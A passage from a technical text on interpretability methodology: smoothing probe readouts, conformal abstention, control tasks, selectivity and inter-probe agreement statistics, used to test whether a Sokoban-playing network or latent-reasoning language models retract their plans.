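Averaging the readouts over time is another way to suppress brief changes. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with probes that predict whether a language model's final response will be harmful. When a probe read one token at a time, its probability changed by 0.26 on average between neighbouring tokens. Averaging the activations over all tokens so far gave a smooth signal and much better predictions, but the signal became less responsive as the text grew longer.

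This is a serious drawback for detecting retractions. If a readout is fully "right" for 50 ticks and then switches to fully "down", its running average takes another 50 ticks to reach the halfway point. Chrabąszcz and colleagues preferred to keep the highest value each feature had reached so far. That can work well for predicting harm, but a strong sign of an early plan would stay in the pooled features after the network had dropped the plan.

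A hidden Markov model, which Shibata applied to employment surveys, is a more flexible way to smooth readouts. Suppose the plan changes with probability 1% at each tick, 5% of readouts are wrong, errors are independent, and the probe has read "right" for a long time. The model's probability that the plan is now "down" rises to 17% after one "down" readout, 80% after two and 99% after three. This resembles a two-step persistence rule, except that the model gives a probability at every tick.

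Those figures use only past and present readouts, an approach called filtering. Smoothing in the strict sense also uses later ones, which can erase a real retraction. If the readout returns to "right" after a single "down", the probability of "down" at that tick falls from 17% to 0.2%. If it returns after two "down" readouts, the 80% becomes 4%. Even after three in a row, the revised probability is at most 46% at each of the three ticks. The smoothed estimate would be that the plan was probably "right" throughout, even if the network had dropped it for a full step.

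This result follows from setting s to 1%, which makes two changes of plan unlikely. The researcher has therefore assumed that brief retractions are rare, and can't use the smoothed result as evidence that they are. Filtering, which uses no later data, is safer for detecting retractions. A researcher who does use later data should report the unsmoothed readouts alongside the smoothed ones.

### A procedure for detecting retractions

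The following procedure applies to one square and combines a high threshold H and a low threshold L with a persistence rule of k ticks.

1. Calibrate the probe separately for each tick of a step.
2. Record a direction as the plan when its probability has been at least H for k ticks in a row.
3. Keep this record as long as the probability stays above L, even if it falls below H.
4. If the agent makes the recorded push, mark an execution and return to step 2.
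5. If the probability stays at or below L for k ticks in a row without an execution, mark a candidate retraction at the first of those ticks.
6. Return to step 2, and note whether a new direction replaces the old one.
7. Apply the same procedure to episodes with a fixed plan, and compare the rates of candidate retractions.

The result of step 5 is only a candidate because a long-lasting probe error could meet the same conditions. Setting H above 50% prevents two directions from both qualifying in step 2.

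### Letting the probe abstain

Thresholds such as 80% and 40% are somewhat arbitrary. Conformal prediction replaces them with a threshold set from labelled data and a chosen error rate α. For each of n calibration readouts, the researcher computes a score of 1 minus the probability that the probe assigned to the correct class. The threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the scores are sorted in ascending order. For a new readout, the prediction set contains every class whose score is no higher than the threshold.

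With 99 calibration readouts and α = 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If this is 0.7, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 30%. A readout of 85% "right" gives the set {right}, but one of 50% "right" and 40% "down" gives {right, down}, which counts as an abstention. A researcher could count a flip only when the set changes from {right} to {down}, allowing abstentions in between. The change then has a time range instead of an exact tick, which often reflects the uncertainty better.

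The set contains the correct class at least 90% of the time on average if the calibration and test readouts are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probabilities. Readouts from neighbouring ticks of one episode are not exchangeable. One remedy is to draw one random readout from each calibration episode and apply the guarantee to one random readout from a new episode. Calibrating on easy levels and testing on hard ones would also break exchangeability.

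The guarantee, when it holds, applies only to the average over all readouts. If 2% of readouts come just after a flip, the sets could be wrong on every one of them and still be right 90% of the time overall. The guarantee also does not mean that 90% of the single-class sets are right, since larger sets may be right more often. If the labels record what the agent eventually did, the guarantee applies to that action and not to the agent's plan at the time of the readout.

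Ashok and May used a simpler rule. They chose the lowest confidence threshold at which at least 90% of the probe's predictions on separate validation data were correct, and the probe abstained below it. On eight sets of multiple-choice questions, the probes made predictions for 37% of the questions on average. When the probes predicted whether a model would refuse a request or decline to answer a question, they covered 15% to 83% of cases, depending on the dataset, and more than 90% of their predictions were correct. But when they predicted whether a model would follow a required output format, accuracy fell to 84% on one dataset, below the target. A threshold that meets its target on validation data may therefore miss it on new data, and a study of retractions should report both the probe's accuracy and how often it abstained.

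### Choosing the settings

A researcher who tries many thresholds on the same episodes can nearly always find one that produces convincing retractions. The data should therefore be split into three parts, one for training the probe, one for calibrating it and choosing H, L, k or α, and one for the final count. No level should appear in more than one part, because neighbouring ticks of the same level are too similar to serve as independent tests.

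Results should also cover a range of settings, for instance four values of H between 60% and 90% and values of k from one to six ticks. Stricter rules will usually reduce the number of candidate retractions, so comparing with fixed-plan episodes under the same settings is more informative than the raw counts. If hard levels have more candidate retractions at nearly every setting, the choice of settings can't explain the difference. If the difference appears only when k is one tick, it could come from brief retractions or brief probe errors, and changing the thresholds won't distinguish between them.

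## Control tasks and comparison networks

A well-calibrated probe may still have learned to compute plans that the network doesn't represent. Language model researchers had the same worry about probes that identify nouns and verbs. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring the problem by training the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels.

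### Arbitrary labels and selectivity

Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe gives each word one of 45 tags, such as "noun" or "verb". For the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and kept it the same in every sentence. If "dog" drew "adverb", every "dog" in the training and test data became an adverb. A language model has no reason to represent such labels, so a probe should be able to predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as

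selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table gives their results for probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear one on real tags, but it was far better at memorizing random ones. Its accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, but it did not reliably make the nonlinear ones more selective.

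Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0). Probes may be more accurate on the first layer simply because individual words are easier to recognize there.

The linear ELMo probe had about 46,000 weights, whereas the single-square Sokoban probe has only 160, so it can memorize very little. The Sokoban probe's selectivity would probably be high, but a researcher would have to measure it with macro F1 instead of accuracy. If "never" were as common among the arbitrary labels as among the real ones, even a perfect plan probe would have an accuracy-based selectivity of only about ten points.

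### The case for powerful probes

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that a probe isn't wrong merely because it is powerful. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, the amount that a network's state R reveals about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the state is known. No probe can extract more information than the state contains, so every probe gives a lower bound on that information, and the best-performing probe gives the tightest one. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a state that encodes the answer. Pimentel and colleagues also point out that the ideal solution to the control task is a lookup table. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore favours those that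 are bad at memorizing, even though knowing a language involves a lot of memorization.

Pimentel and colleagues accept that, by their argument, if no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences themselves. The amount of information therefore can't show what the network has computed. But a network can make information easier to extract, and they recommend that future research measure ease of extraction.

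An overly powerful probe is a more serious problem when studying retractions. During thinking steps, the board and the current state determine every later state, so a decoder powerful enough to carry out the rest of the network's computation could work out the final plan from the first tick. If the labels recorded the agent's eventual moves, this decoder would outperform every simpler probe, but its output would never change, however often the network changed its plan. Besides reducing memorization, limiting a probe's power therefore helps ensure that it reads the current plan rather than computing the final one.

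Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easy information is to extract. They calculate how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the network's states. In one version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both sides train the same probe on all the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. If there are K classes and t₁ labels in the first block, the total length is

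L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label)

where the sum covers all later labels and p(label) is the probability that the latest probe gave to the correct one. A correct label with a probability of 50% costs one bit, and one with 99% costs about 0.014 bits. If a probe can learn the pattern from a few examples, the later labels are cheap to send and the code is short.

On ELMo's first layer, a nonlinear probe was 97.5% accurate on real tags and 91.9% on random tags. The description lengths differed much more, at 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random tags. One layer lower, where ELMo represents each word without its context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%, compared with 93.7%), but their description length was still about 75% longer. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. Eight were more accurate on the random tags, but none gave the random tags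 a shorter description length.

A later objection challenges the assumption that only the probe can learn arbitrary labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) queried a language model through prompts instead of training a separate classifier. Accuracy on random tags was 74.48%, less than 20 points below accuracy on real ones. This gap made prompting the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested that it was the most selective. The language model itself may therefore help with arbitrary labels, perhaps by making words easy to recognize. Control tasks are still used despite these objections, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents selectivity as a baseline for probes.

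### Why selectivity doesn't measure flips

Selectivity is an average over separate readouts. Shuffling the ticks of every episode, while keeping each readout with its label, would change the number of flips but not the selectivity. Accuracy would also stay the same, as would description length if the labels are sent in random order. Two equally selective probes can therefore have very different baseline flip rates if one probe's errors last longer than the other's.

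The invented probe with the margin 2p + q had only two weights, so it could memorize almost nothing and would be highly selective. Its readout still flipped when q fell and the plan stayed the same. A huge probe that recognized each level from its walls and had memorized the solution would be unselective, but its readout would not change during thinking steps.

Control labels can partly account for time. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a chain of reasoning into another run would succeed. Copying states from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from information about position. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same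 position.

All 50 probes in the main analysis had a higher AUROC (the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure) on the true labels than on the shuffled labels, so they had learned more than position. This difference, called selectivity, averaged 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another. However, these controls score each state separately and do not measure how often a readout flips.

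### A proposed control for flips

A control for flips needs arbitrary labels that last as long as real plan labels do. The proposed design below adapts Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, and all its numbers are illustrative.

To compare flip rates, a researcher can base control labels on the walls, which never move. Each of a floor square's eight neighbours is either a wall or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 patterns of surrounding walls. The researcher assigns each pattern a random class, keeping "never" and the four directions as common as they are in the real labels, and trains a probe of the usual design to predict these classes from the network's state. A square's control label stays the same for the whole level, so every flip by the control probe is false. The researcher counts flips by both probes over the same stretches of ticks, each as long as a real plan label lasted.

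Suppose the plan probe flips in 3% of comparisons. If the control probe flips in 2.8%, general movement in the network's state could explain nearly all of the plan probe's flips. If the control probe flips in only 0.3%, general movement can't explain most of them, although a feature that affects only the plan probe still could.

The comparison is fair only if the two probes are about equally good. A linear probe with 160 weights would learn 256 arbitrary patterns badly, and a bad probe tends to have small margins and predictions that flip easily. The researcher could sort the patterns into a few broad groups, such as by the number of adjacent walls, so that both probes have similar macro F1 scores. Comparing only readouts with similar margins would also help.

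Testing timing requires different labels. The researcher first finds out what the agent would do if planning stopped after each thinking step, which gives each square a history, such as "right, right, right, down, down". Swapping these histories between levels preserves how long each label lasts and when plans usually change, but removes the link between the labels and the network's state.

Ten thinking steps have nine gaps between them, so if flips and changes of plan were spread evenly, a flip would coincide with a single change of plan one time in nine by chance. Both probably cluster near the start, which makes coincidences more common, and the swapped histories can be used to measure how much more common. If 60% of flips coincide with a change in the level's own history but only 25% with a change in a swapped one, shared timing can't explain the difference. The researcher should also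 look for flips shortly before a change, because a probe that has learned to predict the later plan would flip too early.

### Probes that read only the board

Bush and colleagues compared their probes on the network's state with baseline probes on the board, which the network receives as seven numbers per square. The baseline's low scores show that a linear formula can't predict the agent's moves from the visible contents of a square. Widening the input from one square to a three-by-three patch helped the board probes much more than the state probes. This suggests the network had already gathered information about the surrounding squares at each position.

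The comparison is somewhat uneven because the state at one position can contain information from the whole board, whereas the baseline probes receive at most nine squares. A decoder that received the whole board and could search for solutions might predict many of the agent's pushes without using the network. The baseline therefore rules out a simple local shortcut, but not every way a decoder could compute the plan itself.

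The board doesn't change during thinking steps, so a probe trained only on the board can't flip. Flips in the state probe therefore can't come from new input, but they could be either retractions or misreadings.

The baseline probe would be more informative if it received the tick number as well as the board. It could then flip at regular times, such as every third tick, which would show how much of the state probe's flipping a simple clock could reproduce. A board-only probe can already flip in ordinary play because the agent and the boxes move. While the agent paces, only its position changes, so the board-only probe's flips would show how much that change alone can affect a readout.

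### Random weights and early training

A network with random weights has the same structure as the trained network but has learned nothing. Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy that kept the trained word vectors and had random weights in every layer above them. On the first layer above the word vectors, part-of-speech probes were 97.8% accurate for the trained model and 95.7% for the random one. Probes on the word vectors alone were 91.3% accurate, so mixing in information from neighbouring words helped even when the mixing was random. The two networks differed more clearly in description length, which was 192 kilobits for the trained model and 294 for the random one.

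A DRC with random weights would also mix information from neighbouring squares, so it would be a fairer comparison than the board alone. It has no learned plan, so none of its flips could be retractions. However, its state might settle much sooner than a trained network's, or swing more widely, so a low flip rate would not show that the same kind of probe is stable on the trained network.

Networks from early in training are closer to the finished one. Bush and colleagues saved their network after every million game steps for the first 50 million. For each saved version, they trained new probes and counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it solved when given five extra thinking steps. The versions with higher probe scores gained more from the extra steps. This fits the idea that extra thinking helps by improving the decoded plans, but many things improve together during training,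 so the correlation can't show that one caused the other.

The same saved networks could help interpret flips. If a version that gains nothing from extra thinking flips as often as the finished network, and at similar margins, the flips are poor evidence of useful revision. But that version might still be retracting plans without improving them.

### Search-like patterns without the proposed mechanism

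In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested claims about latent reasoning models by using networks trained without the supposed ability. Latent reasoning models are language models that do some of their reasoning in hidden states, called latent thoughts, instead of in written words. The two models they studied, Coconut and CODI, take each latent thought as their next input. Coconut is trained in stages that gradually replace written reasoning with latent thoughts, while CODI learns to compress written reasoning into them.

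Earlier research had interpreted Coconut's latent thoughts as a breadth-first search for a path through a graph, which explores all the nearest options before moving further away. As the number of latent thoughts grew, the readout more often gave its highest probability to a node that led to the goal, and the probabilities became less spread out. If the recurrence (the feedback of each thought into the next) caused this pattern, removing the recurrence should weaken it.

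Aswal and colleagues used a control called Pause-as-Thought, which keeps Coconut's format and curriculum but removes the recurrence by replacing fed-back thoughts with learned placeholder tokens. Another control kept the recurrence but disturbed the curriculum by drawing 30% of training updates from other stages. The table gives their GPT-2 results as the share of problems in which the top-ranked node led to the goal.

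| Network | Recurrence | Curriculum | No thoughts | Four thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | Yes | Staged | 63.8% | 92.9% |
| Pause-as-Thought | No | Staged | 65.1% | 97.3% |
| Disturbed Coconut | Yes | Mixed stages | 90.7% | 70.9% |
| CODI | Yes | None | 64.4% | 78.6% |
| GPT-2 trained on written reasoning | No | None | 84.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-2 without task training | No | None | 81.3% | 57.7% |

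The control without recurrence reproduced the pattern at least as well as Coconut, and the control with a disturbed curriculum reversed it. Recurrence is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the pattern. GPT-2 without task training solved only 2.4% of the problems, but its top-ranked node was right 81.3% of the time before any thoughts. A single good readout is weak evidence of search, since the prompt may contain cues that help rank the nodes. The columns aren't fully comparable, because the test after four thoughts is applied deeper in the graph and fewer problems are deep enough to include (182, compared with 461).

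Pause-as-Thought solved 95.4% of the problems, so the pattern in its readouts may still reflect real progress towards the answer. Neither ordinary GPT-2 control showed the rise, which suggests that some kind of training on the task with thought positions matters.

The second claim was that CODI uses latent thoughts as a scratchpad for arithmetic. The share of problems in which the logit lens decoded a correct intermediate result alternated between high and low at successive positions (75.1%, 0.5%, 73.0%, 0.4% and so on). GPT-2 trained only on written reasoning had never learned to use latent thoughts, yet its rates also alternated (51.6%, 7.1%, 40.6% and 10.3%), so the alternation can't be specific to CODI's training method. CODI doesn't need it to solve the problems either, because a version built on the larger model Llama-3.2-1B lost the strict alternation and was slightly more accurate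 than the GPT-2 version. Without these comparisons, someone might conclude from the readouts that CODI repeatedly drops a result and recovers it.

The decoded results were also out of order. The first thought matched the first step of the written solution in 63.9% of problems, but the third thought matched the third step in only 15.3%.

Aswal and colleagues also removed the latent thoughts. Coconut's accuracy on the graph task fell only from 98.0% to 97.8%, so its most search-like readouts came from a task in which it didn't need the thoughts. On arithmetic, its accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7%. They conclude that decodable patterns alone can't establish how a model reasons, and that claims about its reasoning need matched controls and causal tests.

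The researchers also reject a simple division between thoughts a model uses and thoughts it ignores. In the Llama version of Coconut, accuracy on the graph task was still 99.6% after they removed the thoughts. But when they amplified the directions in the thoughts to which the output was most sensitive by a factor of ten, 93% of the answers changed. Amplifying the same number of random directions changed none. The experiments used small models with at most seven thought positions, so the results may differ in larger models.

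### A control with ordinary text

A control can also change the task while keeping the network. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied whether language models plan the rhyme of a couplet before writing its second line. They trained probes on the state at the line break to predict the rhyming word, which came eight tokens later on average. As a negative control, they trained similar probes to predict the token eight places ahead in ordinary text. In the three largest models they tested, the control probes did no better than a baseline that used only token frequencies.

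The probes did much better on couplets than on ordinary text, so they can't predict the token eight positions ahead in just any text. But ordinary text is not a close control, because it seldom restricts the eighth token as strongly as the last word of a couplet's first line restricts the rhyme. The state at the line break might only contain information about that last word. A closer control would use the same first lines and ask the model to continue without rhyming.

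Ma and Rui then replaced the state at the line break with the state from a prompt that called for a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the new rhyme appeared in up to 63% of completions. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it almost never appeared, although probes could also decode rhyme information at the line break. These two models relied on the last word of the first line instead. A flip in a probe's output at the line break in these models would be weak evidence of a retraction, because replacing the state there hardly affects the rhyme.

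### What each control can exclude

The exclusions below apply when the control gives a clearly different result from the plan probe on the original network.

| Control | What it can exclude | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary labels and selectivity | The probe could have memorized any labels equally well | False flips from features that accompany the plan |
| Fixed labels based on walls | General movement in the state causes most flips | Disturbances that affect only the plan probe |
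| Plan histories from other levels | Flips and plan changes coincide only because both tend to happen at certain times | Probe errors set off by the same events as plan changes |
| Board-only probe during thinking steps | New input causes the flips | Misreading of the changing state |
| Random-weight network | The network's structure and input are enough to produce the readouts | Instability that arises only after training |
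| Network trained without the proposed mechanism | Training on the task is enough to produce the pattern | A pattern that the network doesn't use |
| Same network on ordinary text | The probe would succeed on any material | Information that is present but doesn't guide the output |

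## Agreement between independently trained probes

A researcher who doubts one probe can train a second and check whether both flip at the same moment. If the probes' errors are independent, they will seldom coincide, so a flip in both probably reflects a change of plan. But two probes usually read the same network state, often the same 32 numbers, so a disturbance in those numbers can make both flip even when the plan hasn't changed.

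### Joint false alarms

Suppose that probes A and B each flip with probability q on a step where the plan stays fixed. Let a be 1 if A flips and 0 if it doesn't, and define b in the same way for B. Each variable has a mean of q and a variance of q(1 − q). If r is the correlation between a and b, their covariance is r · q(1 − q). The covariance also equals P(both flip) − q², so

P(both flip) = q² + r · q(1 − q)

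With q = 0.05 and independent probes, both flip falsely on 0.25% of steps. With r = 0.6, the figure is 0.0025 + 0.0285 = 3.1%, about 12 times as high. (Here r compares two probes at the same step, not one probe at successive steps.)

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that makes this correlation easier to picture. One classifier copies the other's response with probability r, and otherwise responds independently at the same rate. If A flips falsely, B also flips with probability r + (1 − r)q, which is 0.62 in this example.

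Suppose that the plan changes on 1% of steps and that both probes flip at every change. Before the researcher checks B, a flip in A has a 17% chance of being real. If B also flips, the chance rises to 80% if the probes' false flips are independent, but only to 25% if they are correlated at r = 0.6. Requiring both probes to flip can also miss real changes. If each probe catches 80% of retractions and their misses are independent, both catch only 64%.

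More probes of the same kind add little. Correlation reduces their information just as it does for readouts from the same episode, so n probes whose errors have an average correlation r carry about as much information as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent probes. Five probes with r = 0.6 are worth about 1.5, and no number of them is worth more than 1.7. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this formula to ten language-model judges that chose the better of two responses. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten judges worth about 3.5 independent ones. The formula describes how precisely the group estimates an average, so it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

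More accurate judges were not more independent. Three judges from different companies were each 91–93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. An average correlation can also conceal a small group that shares a weakness. If a researcher takes a vote among four probes on the third layer and one on the first, the third-layer probes can outvote the first-layer probe every time they make the same mistake.

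### What a new random seed changes

The easiest way to get a second probe is to train the same design again with a new random seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the training data. For a linear probe, this may change almost nothing. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty minimizes

L(W) = −(average log-probability of the correct class) + λ|W|²

where W contains all the weights and λ is a positive constant. The first term is convex, so it has no separate valleys in which training could get stuck. The penalty makes the whole function strictly convex, so it has exactly one lowest point. If training runs to completion, every seed leads to the same weights and every pair of probes has r = 1. Any difference between seeds then shows that the optimization was incomplete, not that the probes offer independent opinions.

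Bush and colleagues trained each Sokoban probe from five seeds. They used AdamW, which shrinks the weights slightly differently from the penalty above, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply. The five probes still seem to have learned much the same thing. Adding their weights to the third layer's activations steered the agent onto a longer path 98.8% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.0 points across the five probes. With random weights, the standard deviation was 37.9 points.

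Seeds can matter more when data are scarce. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, trained linear probes on language models to identify who is meant to leave in sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave". They tested each of 48 sentences with a probe trained on the other 47, and repeated this with three seeds. The results varied most for one model, where accuracy was 60.4%, 47.9% and 62.5% across the three seeds, a standard deviation of 6.4 points, or about three sentences. The probes had no regularization and far more input activations than training sentences, so many different sets of weights could probably fit the training data perfectly. Training also stopped after 100 passes, whether or not it had converged.

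This spread in accuracy doesn't show whether the probes gave the same answers. For Llama-3.2-1B Instruct, all three seeds scored 62.5%, or 30 of 48 sentences. Any two of them could have been right about the same 30 sentences, or they could have both been right about only 12 and disagreed on the other 36.

### Equal accuracy, different answers

In machine learning, churn is the fraction of examples on which two models give different predictions. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) shows that churn can't exceed the sum of the two models' error rates, because at least one model must be wrong wherever they differ. Churn can be anywhere between zero and that limit, so accuracy doesn't determine it.

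In one experiment, five image classifiers that differed only in their random choices had an average accuracy of 91.66%, with a standard deviation of 0.12 percentage points, but pairs of them disagreed on an average of about 8% of images. Using the same starting weights reduced this to 5.7%, while using only the same order of training data left it almost unchanged. Deep networks have many good solutions, so these figures are more relevant to nonlinear probes than to linear ones.

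Resampling the training data can have a larger effect than changing the random seed. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) trained small networks to predict the properties of chemicals, each on a new random sample from the same training set. Across nine datasets, two such networks differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 points but disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of test items. Averaging five networks trained on different samples cut the disagreement by 40–54%, while averaging five that shared a sample but had different seeds did not reliably reduce it.

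Rare classes were less stable. In a dataset where 30% of the molecules were positive, networks disagreed on 25.1% of the positive cases and 8.2% of the negative ones. Arrows on a Sokoban map could be less stable than blank squares for the same reason. Prastalo and Jablonka warn that low churn doesn't mean a model is right, because it can make the same mistake every time.

Disagreement can still help find fragile predictions. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) found that datasets on which equally good models disagreed more also had more churn when the training data changed. In the chemistry study, training one extra network and checking the 30% of items with the most disagreement caught 48–83% of the changes that further retraining would cause. A researcher could use a second probe in the same way to find squares where a flip needs stronger evidence.

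However, two probes can agree on nearly all readouts and still never flip at the same tick. Suppose each probe makes five one-tick errors in 1,000 ticks, and no two errors coincide or fall on neighbouring ticks. The probes agree on 99% of readouts, but each error causes two flips, so each probe flips ten times and none of these flips coincide.

### Stronger kinds of variation

Two models can differ in design and still make the same mistakes. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared 16 image classifiers with people on three kinds of altered images. Despite their different structures, the classifiers' errors matched one another more closely than people's errors did.

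*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared models with similar accuracy but different training. Their errors overlapped most when only the starting weights differed, and progressively less when the models differed in training settings, architecture, training objective and dataset, in that order. Combining a typical classifier (76.5% accuracy) with a very different one (75.5%) raised accuracy to 83.4%. So two probes should differ in something more basic than their seeds, although this study trained whole networks, whereas a probe can't change the state it reads.

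| What differs between the probes | What they still share |
|---|---|
| Random seed | Activations, labels and training episodes |
| Training episodes | Activations and type of label |
| Linear or nonlinear design | Activations and labels |
| Target definition | Activations |
| Set of units | Labels, and disturbances that reach both sets |
| Layer | Labels, and signals that pass between layers |

Training the probes on separate episodes is probably a weak test for Sokoban. Bush and colleagues had nearly seven million labelled squares to fit 160 weights, so two halves of this dataset would probably give almost the same linear probe. The chemistry datasets had between 304 and 4,658 training items, so chance differences between samples mattered much more. Training one probe on easy levels and another on hard ones would be a stronger test than splitting similar levels at random.

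A linear and a nonlinear probe combine the activations differently, so a misleading activation may change one probe's output without changing the other's. But if both are trained on labels that record the agent's eventual moves, both can miss a change of plan, so it is better to train the second probe on labels from runs in which planning stopped early.

Bush and colleagues' two targets, agent approach direction and box push direction, allow another check. The agent can push a box off a square only by stepping onto that square, and the agent and the box move in the same direction. The two targets therefore have the same correct answer for any square that currently holds a box. If the network abandons its planned next push there, both probes' outputs should change. On an empty square the two answers can differ, since the agent may walk across it before pushing a box there.

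A researcher could train two probes on disjoint sets of units, for example by dividing a layer's 32 channels at random into two sets of 16. If both probes flip from "right" to "down", no single channel can have caused both flips directly, though a disturbance in one channel could have spread to both sets on earlier ticks. A random division may also put most of the channels for one direction in the same set and leave the other probe weak, so the researcher should repeat the test with several divisions.

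### Training the network again

Training a second network, rather than a second probe on the same network, shows whether networks of this kind generally revise their plans. It can't confirm that the first network did so at tick 7 of a particular level, because the second network has its own plans and may choose the right route from the start. If the second network's readout doesn't flip, that is no evidence against a retraction in the first.

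Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained versions of the language model Gemma-2-2B on either correct or incorrect answers, using three seeds. With each seed, linear probes could distinguish the two versions perfectly from the second layer. The finding therefore doesn't depend on one training run, but repeating the training doesn't check the probe's output for any single state.

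### Measuring agreement on flips

Two probes that each flip on 5% of steps, independently, agree on

0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%

of steps by chance, because on most steps neither flips. As *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (2022) recounts, Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for chance agreement in 1960. Cohen's kappa is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The table shows 2,000 steps for two probes that each flip on 5% of them, with r = 0.6.

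| | B flips | B doesn't flip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flips | 62 | 38 | 100 |
| A doesn't flip | 38 | 1,862 | 1,900 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

The probes agree on 1,924 steps (96.2%), so κ = (0.962 − 0.905) / 0.095 = 0.6. If the probes were independent, they would share about five flips instead of 62, but their raw agreement would be only 5.7 percentage points lower. When both probes flip equally often, κ equals both the correlation r and the copying probability in the model that Klein and colleagues describe.

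A high kappa doesn't show whether the shared flips come from the plan or from a shared disturbance. To separate these, a researcher can first count joint flips in episodes with a fixed plan. If j is the rate of joint flips there, f_AB is the rate in the episodes of interest, and both probes flip at every real change, the plan changes at a rate of

s = (f_AB − j) / (1 − j)

Suppose each probe flips on 5% of steps in hard levels. With the measured j of 3.1%, s is about 2.0%. If we instead assumed that the probes flip independently, j would be 0.25% and s would be 4.8%, more than twice as high.

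Kappa is harder to interpret when the probes have different flip rates. If probe A flips on 10% of steps and probe B on 2%, and every flip in B coincides with one in A, kappa is only 0.31. Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when events are very rare or very common. In *Suckling and allosuckling behavior of dairy calves in indoor dam-rearing systems*, three people recorded events on video and agreed on 85% of those lasting at least 16 seconds, but kappa was 0.21. A study of flips should therefore report the four counts as well as kappa.

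Estimates of kappa can also be very uncertain. In simulations by Klein and colleagues with a true kappa of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, and wider when nearly all responses were the same. A study of probes would have this imbalance because most steps have no flip, so it would need many more than 400 steps.

### Allowing for small differences in timing

Kappa compares the probes tick by tick. If A flips at tick 7 and B at tick 8, kappa counts two disagreements, even if both flips have the same cause. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they compare when nerve cells fire. *Spike timing prediction with active dendrites* (2013) counts two events as a match if they occur within four milliseconds of each other, then subtracts the matches expected by chance.

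The same measure can be adapted to ticks. Let N_A and N_B be the number of flips in each probe, T the number of ticks, and w the largest gap allowed. A window of w ticks on either side contains 2w + 1 ticks, so the expected number of chance matches is about

E = (2w + 1) · N_A · N_B / T

If M is the observed number of matches, the adjusted score is

Γ = (M − E) / [½(N_A + N_B)(1 − E/N_A)]

When w = 0 and the numbers of flips are equal, this is Cohen's kappa. Each flip should match at most one other flip. *Quantifying spike train synchrony and directionality* (2025) ensures this by limiting the window around each event to half the distance to its nearest neighbour.

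In the following invented example, two probes each flip eight times in 300 ticks. One pair of flips coincides exactly, four pairs are one tick apart, and one pair is two ticks apart. The other two flips in each probe have no match.

| Largest gap allowed | Matches | Expected by chance | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ticks | 1 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 1 tick | 5 | 0.6 | 0.59 |
| 2 ticks | 6 | 1.1 | 0.71 |
| 5 ticks | 6 | 2.3 | 0.65 |

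The score rises until the window is wide enough to include every real pair, then falls because a wider window adds only chance matches. As with thresholds, a researcher should choose the window in advance or report scores for several windows.

The formula for E assumes that flips are spread evenly over time. If they cluster in the first few ticks, comparing A's flips in one episode with B's in another gives a better estimate. The direction of the flips also matters. If A changes from "right" to "down" and B from "right" to "never", both changes indicate that the network dropped the old push, which is enough to support a retraction even though they differ on what replaced it.

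### When disagreement is informative

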